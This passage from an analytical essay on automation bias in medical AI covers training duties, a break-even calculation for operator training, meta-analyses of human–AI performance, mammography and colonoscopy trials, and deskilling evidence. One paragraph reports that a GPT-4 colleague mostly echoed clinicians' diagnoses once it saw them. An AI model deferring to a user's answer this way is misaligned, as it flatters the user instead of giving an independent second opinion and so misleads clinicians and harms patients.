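Skitka and colleagues' warning, which was meant to make participants aware of automation bias, reduced commission errors but did not affect omission errors. So even if a provider explained automation bias to every radiologist, they might still overlook just as many of the cancers that its network misses. The duty to explain a system's limitations is more promising, because it could lead providers to publish where their products are weak and supply practice cases from those areas.

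A hospital could probably meet Article 4 with a general lecture, the kind of training with the least evidence behind it. Article 26 is stricter because it requires competence as well as training, and a certificate of attendance is poor evidence of competence. The hospital could get better evidence by planting errors in the product's output, both false alarms and missed cancers, and measuring what share its radiologists catch and how often they overrule the product when it is right.

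## Testing the operator and the decision aid together

To judge whether the aid leaves patients better off, a hospital has to know how staff respond to planted errors, how often the aid is wrong in real use, and how well staff would do without it.

The aid's own accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate people will be when they use it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the aid was right 73% of the time on two different tasks, with the same interface. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the aid, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, better than either people or the aid did alone.

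If the person and the aid made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird group came close to that ceiling, but the review group fell far short. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

But expert operators can gain little from an excellent aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

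### Three measurements and a break-even point

Let $w$ be the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, $e_R$ the operators' error rate when it is right, and $e_W$ their error rate when it is wrong. In $N$ cases, the expected number of errors is

$$N\,[(1-w)\,e_R + w\,e_W].$$

Suppose an aid is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Operators decide correctly 97% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. A training course then teaches them to be more sceptical. Their accuracy rises to 70% when the aid is wrong but falls to 95% when it is right.

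| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 950 cases where the aid is right | 28.5 | 47.5 |
| Errors in the 50 cases where the aid is wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Total errors | 53.5 | 62.5 |

The course prevents 10 errors but causes 19. The aid gives right advice 19 times as often as wrong advice, so a two-point loss on cases with right advice adds more errors than a 20-point gain on the rest removes. The aid alone would make 50 errors, fewer than the operators make with it, before or after the course.

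The course reduces errors only if

$$0.20\,w > 0.02\,(1-w), \quad\text{so}\quad w > \frac{0.02}{0.22} \approx 9.1\%.$$

The same course could therefore be worthwhile for an aid that is wrong in 15% of cases and harmful for one that is wrong in 5%. An aid's accuracy can drift, so the course's value can also change after it ends.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 10 errors the course prevents are mostly missed cancers and the 19 it causes are mostly unnecessary recalls, the hospital may still want the course. The course reduces total harm if the prevented errors do, on average, more than 1.9 times as much harm as the added ones.

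Now suppose researchers test this course in a trial of 1,000 cases and make the aid wrong in half of them. Operators' errors fall by a third, from 265 to 175. The researchers would report a large success, although the course would increase errors by 17% in a hospital where the aid is wrong 5% of the time.

In a trial with six cases per doctor, an aid with a 5% error rate would give each doctor an average of only 0.3 wrong recommendations. Planting errors is therefore an efficient way to measure $e_W$, as long as the researchers report $e_R$ and $e_W$ separately so that a hospital can apply its own value of $w$.

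Even then, the result is only an estimate, because operators who see wrong answers in half the test cases are likely to be warier than they would be in a clinic where 95% of answers are right. A hospital that plants errors itself should therefore scatter a few among thousands of ordinary cases and have a second reader correct any that the operator misses before they affect a patient.

### What experiments on joint performance found

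Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' $g$, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
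| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was slightly larger, −0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist does when deciding whether to recall a patient. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

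These averages don't justify removing the person. An AI that does best on a fixed set of test cases may still need somebody to notice a damaged or mislabelled scan. The results also varied so much between experiments that nobody can predict from the average how a particular product will perform, so a hospital has to test its own.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer one reason for the poor average. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included experiments in which people were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, which gave people little chance to learn to recognise when the aid is wrong.

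When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone ($g$ = +0.30, though the plausible range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse together (−0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues also warn that slow or unreliable feedback, which is all that radiologists usually get about missed cancers, teaches people little.

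A trial by Jabbour and colleagues measured the effects of good and bad advice separately. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states judged the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one.

| Advice | Clinicians' accuracy |
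|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If a product behaved like the standard model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, average accuracy would fall below the level without AI once the bias affected more than about 20% of patients, since $2.9/(2.9+11.3) \approx 0.20$. Even below that share, the affected patients would be worse off than without AI.

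People also follow wrong advice from other people. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Incorrect advice misled them under either label, and it misled emergency and internal medicine doctors more than radiologists. The trials of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan lacked this comparison. The result favours giving physicians practice in testing any diagnosis over warning them about machines.

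### Screening trials that followed patients

Test cases can't show what happens when an aid becomes part of a working service. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, studied this with 105,934 women. In one group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored up to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the images. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

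Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so counting them supplies much of the ground truth that a hospital usually lacks.

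| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial's main test was whether interval cancers rose by less than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the AI-supported service passed, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

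The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening round. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, harmless cancers can also be small, and MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

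MASAI is consistent with the experiments in which AI misled radiologists. Some radiologists in the trial may have overlooked cancers because the AI gave the mammograms low scores. If so, the service found more than enough other cancers to compensate. The trial tested one AI product in one country, and it can't separate the effect of sorting mammograms from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's findings. England has started a larger trial, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

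### Showing how far to trust each answer

A hospital or manufacturer can change what operators see, or when they see it, instead of trying to change their knowledge and skills through training.

The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings attached to individual answers. Its 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. For half the physicians, the screen also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. Each rating shown was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

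Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but half the cases contained errors, so the break-even calculation applies. If the cues had no effect on cases with correct advice, they must have added about 15 points on cases with incorrect advice. For an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, the average gain would then be about 0.8 points. That gain would disappear if the cues also lowered scores by one point where the advice was correct. With about 36 physicians in each group and three correct recommendations each, the trial was too small to detect such a small drop. The cues may instead have improved scores on every case, and the benefit in practice would then be much larger.

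The cues take little of a doctor's time, though the hospital has to run three more models for each recommendation. Their main weakness, shared with the networks that cross-check brain scans, is that they may repeat the aid's mistakes. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis could make a doctor less likely to check it than no light would. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which helped.

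### Explaining the answer

An explanation is meant to let the operator check the aid's reasoning. For images, it is often a heatmap that highlights the areas that most influenced the network's answer.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with AI advice, and then with the advice and heatmaps. The researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about 35% of cases without heatmaps and about 17.5% with them.

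Halving the errors would be an impressive result, but the study's design may exaggerate it. The radiologists saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same images twice. The researchers also altered the network's recommendations rather than the network itself. A heatmap would presumably still fit the original answer, so a mismatch with the altered one could alert the radiologist. When the network itself makes a mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and gives no such clue.

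Other evidence is less favourable. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, a gain that could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations, or of showing the AI's confidence, across their experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that different methods can explain the same answer in contradictory ways, and that a persuasive explanation may increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

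A heatmap also takes time to read. If it added ten seconds to each examination, a radiologist who reads 6,000 a year would spend about 17 extra hours on heatmaps.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists followed altered advice almost as often when they had made their own decision first. Those who saw the advice first followed it in 36.1% of cases, while those who had already decided changed their decision to match it in 33.9%, a difference of four cases in 180. Asking operators to record their own answer first is meant to protect their judgement by making them examine the case before the aid can influence them, but it helps only if they are willing to keep that answer when the aid disagrees.

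*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. The model analysed each written case, compared its diagnoses with the clinician's and criticised both.

| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's own answer, no AI | 75% | – |
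| Clinician answers first, then sees the AI's view | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Clinician sees the AI's view first | 85% | 631 seconds |

Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's view took 57 seconds longer and were no more accurate, though both differences could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's view first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on final diagnoses and next steps. The trial had no planted errors and the AI alone scored about 87%, so it mostly measured how well people use good advice, rather than how well they resist bad advice, which is the reason for answering first.

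The trial also found, unexpectedly, that the AI tended to agree with the clinician when it was given the clinician's answer first. Its analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases the researchers sampled, compared with 3% when it worked alone. Because a second opinion is of little use if it copies the first, the software could analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and hide its analysis until the clinician has committed to an answer.

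Both groups did better than clinicians working alone, unlike the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, who used ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their design. They may be right, but only 8% of their clinicians were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may have contributed.

Another arrangement hides the AI's result from the first readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement found more cancers than ordinary double reading. The AI can't make the first two readers less attentive to a particular image, but it doesn't save them work,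 and each extra flag takes time at the meeting. The radiologists at the meeting know that a case has been flagged, so they can still follow wrong advice.

### Training or redesign

None of these trials directly compared training with a change to the interface. For example, all the physicians in the cue trial had already completed at least ten hours of training on language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

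A 20-hour course, like the one in the Qazi trial, takes as much time as the extra 57 seconds per case would over about 1,260 cases. Its effects may fade, and each new employee needs it. A cue or a fixed order of work takes some time on every case, but it also works for a locum on the first day. A hospital usually can't add a cue to a commercial product without the manufacturer's help, but it can change the order of reading or run a course itself.

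### Loss of skill

Even if an aid improves today's decisions, long use might make operators worse at working without it. In the formula above, this would raise $e_W$, because operators need their own skill to notice when the aid is wrong. If their accuracy when the aid is wrong fell from 50% to 40%, operators in the example would make five more errors per 1,000 cases. Outages would probably matter less. If the aid were unavailable for 1% of cases and unaided accuracy had fallen by six percentage points, operators would make 0.6 more errors per 1,000 cases.

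The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The study covered 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, for about three months before the aid was introduced and three months after.

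| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the aid arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, aid off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, aid on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the aid, detection fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The bottom row is a reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If nothing else had changed, the detection rate with the aid on should have been about 36%, but it was lower than before the aid arrived. Either the doctors' own detection had worsened by more than the aid could make up for, or something else reduced detection on all days.

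The study was observational, so the fall in detection may have had another cause. An obvious one is that Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have spent less time on each examination. The team had no data on how long the doctors took to inspect the bowel. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

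Even if the aid caused the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention on days without it rather than lost skill, which would call for a different remedy. They had an average of 27 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. These matter most for preventing cancer, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate fall.

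If the effect is real, trials may also exaggerate the benefit of AI when their comparison group consists of doctors who use it on other days. The aid appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% compared with examinations without AI in the same months, but detection was lower than in the months before the aid arrived.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter under the same title, object that doctors may simply have redirected their effort, for instance to exposing more of the bowel wall while the AI watched for adenomas. They consider this harmless unless an institution fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the aid is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

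A longer study from Japan found that doctors' detection without the aid did not decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same. Some members of the team had developed the AI system, and the doctors at a single centre may not be typical.

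The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Doctors found large adenomas more often in examinations without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the aid distracts doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but the study was not randomised, and patients with more serious disease may have been more likely to be examined without AI. If so, the matching did not make the groups comparable, which would also weaken the reassuring result about skill.

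### Refresher practice

The usual proposal is regular practice with the aid switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, along with separate records of performance with and without AI. Neither they nor Budzyń and colleagues present a trial in which such practice preserved or restored detection. The argument for it is mainly an analogy with aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

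Practising without AI on real patients can harm them. The randomised trials suggest that AI finds adenomas in eight more patients per 100, so every 100 examinations without it would leave about eight patients with undetected adenomas that it could have helped find. Recorded examinations and simulators avoid this harm and can give immediate feedback, since the trainers already know the answers, but they may not reproduce the fatigue and time pressure of a full clinic.

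Records from days without the aid can also show whether skill is declining, but only slowly. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, with the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for monitoring a scan reader, a centre would need about 330 examinations without AI. A busy centre could collect these within months by pooling its doctors' results. One doctor who switched the aid off for every fifth patient would need to do 1,650 examinations in total, and the decline might be well established before anyone could detect it.
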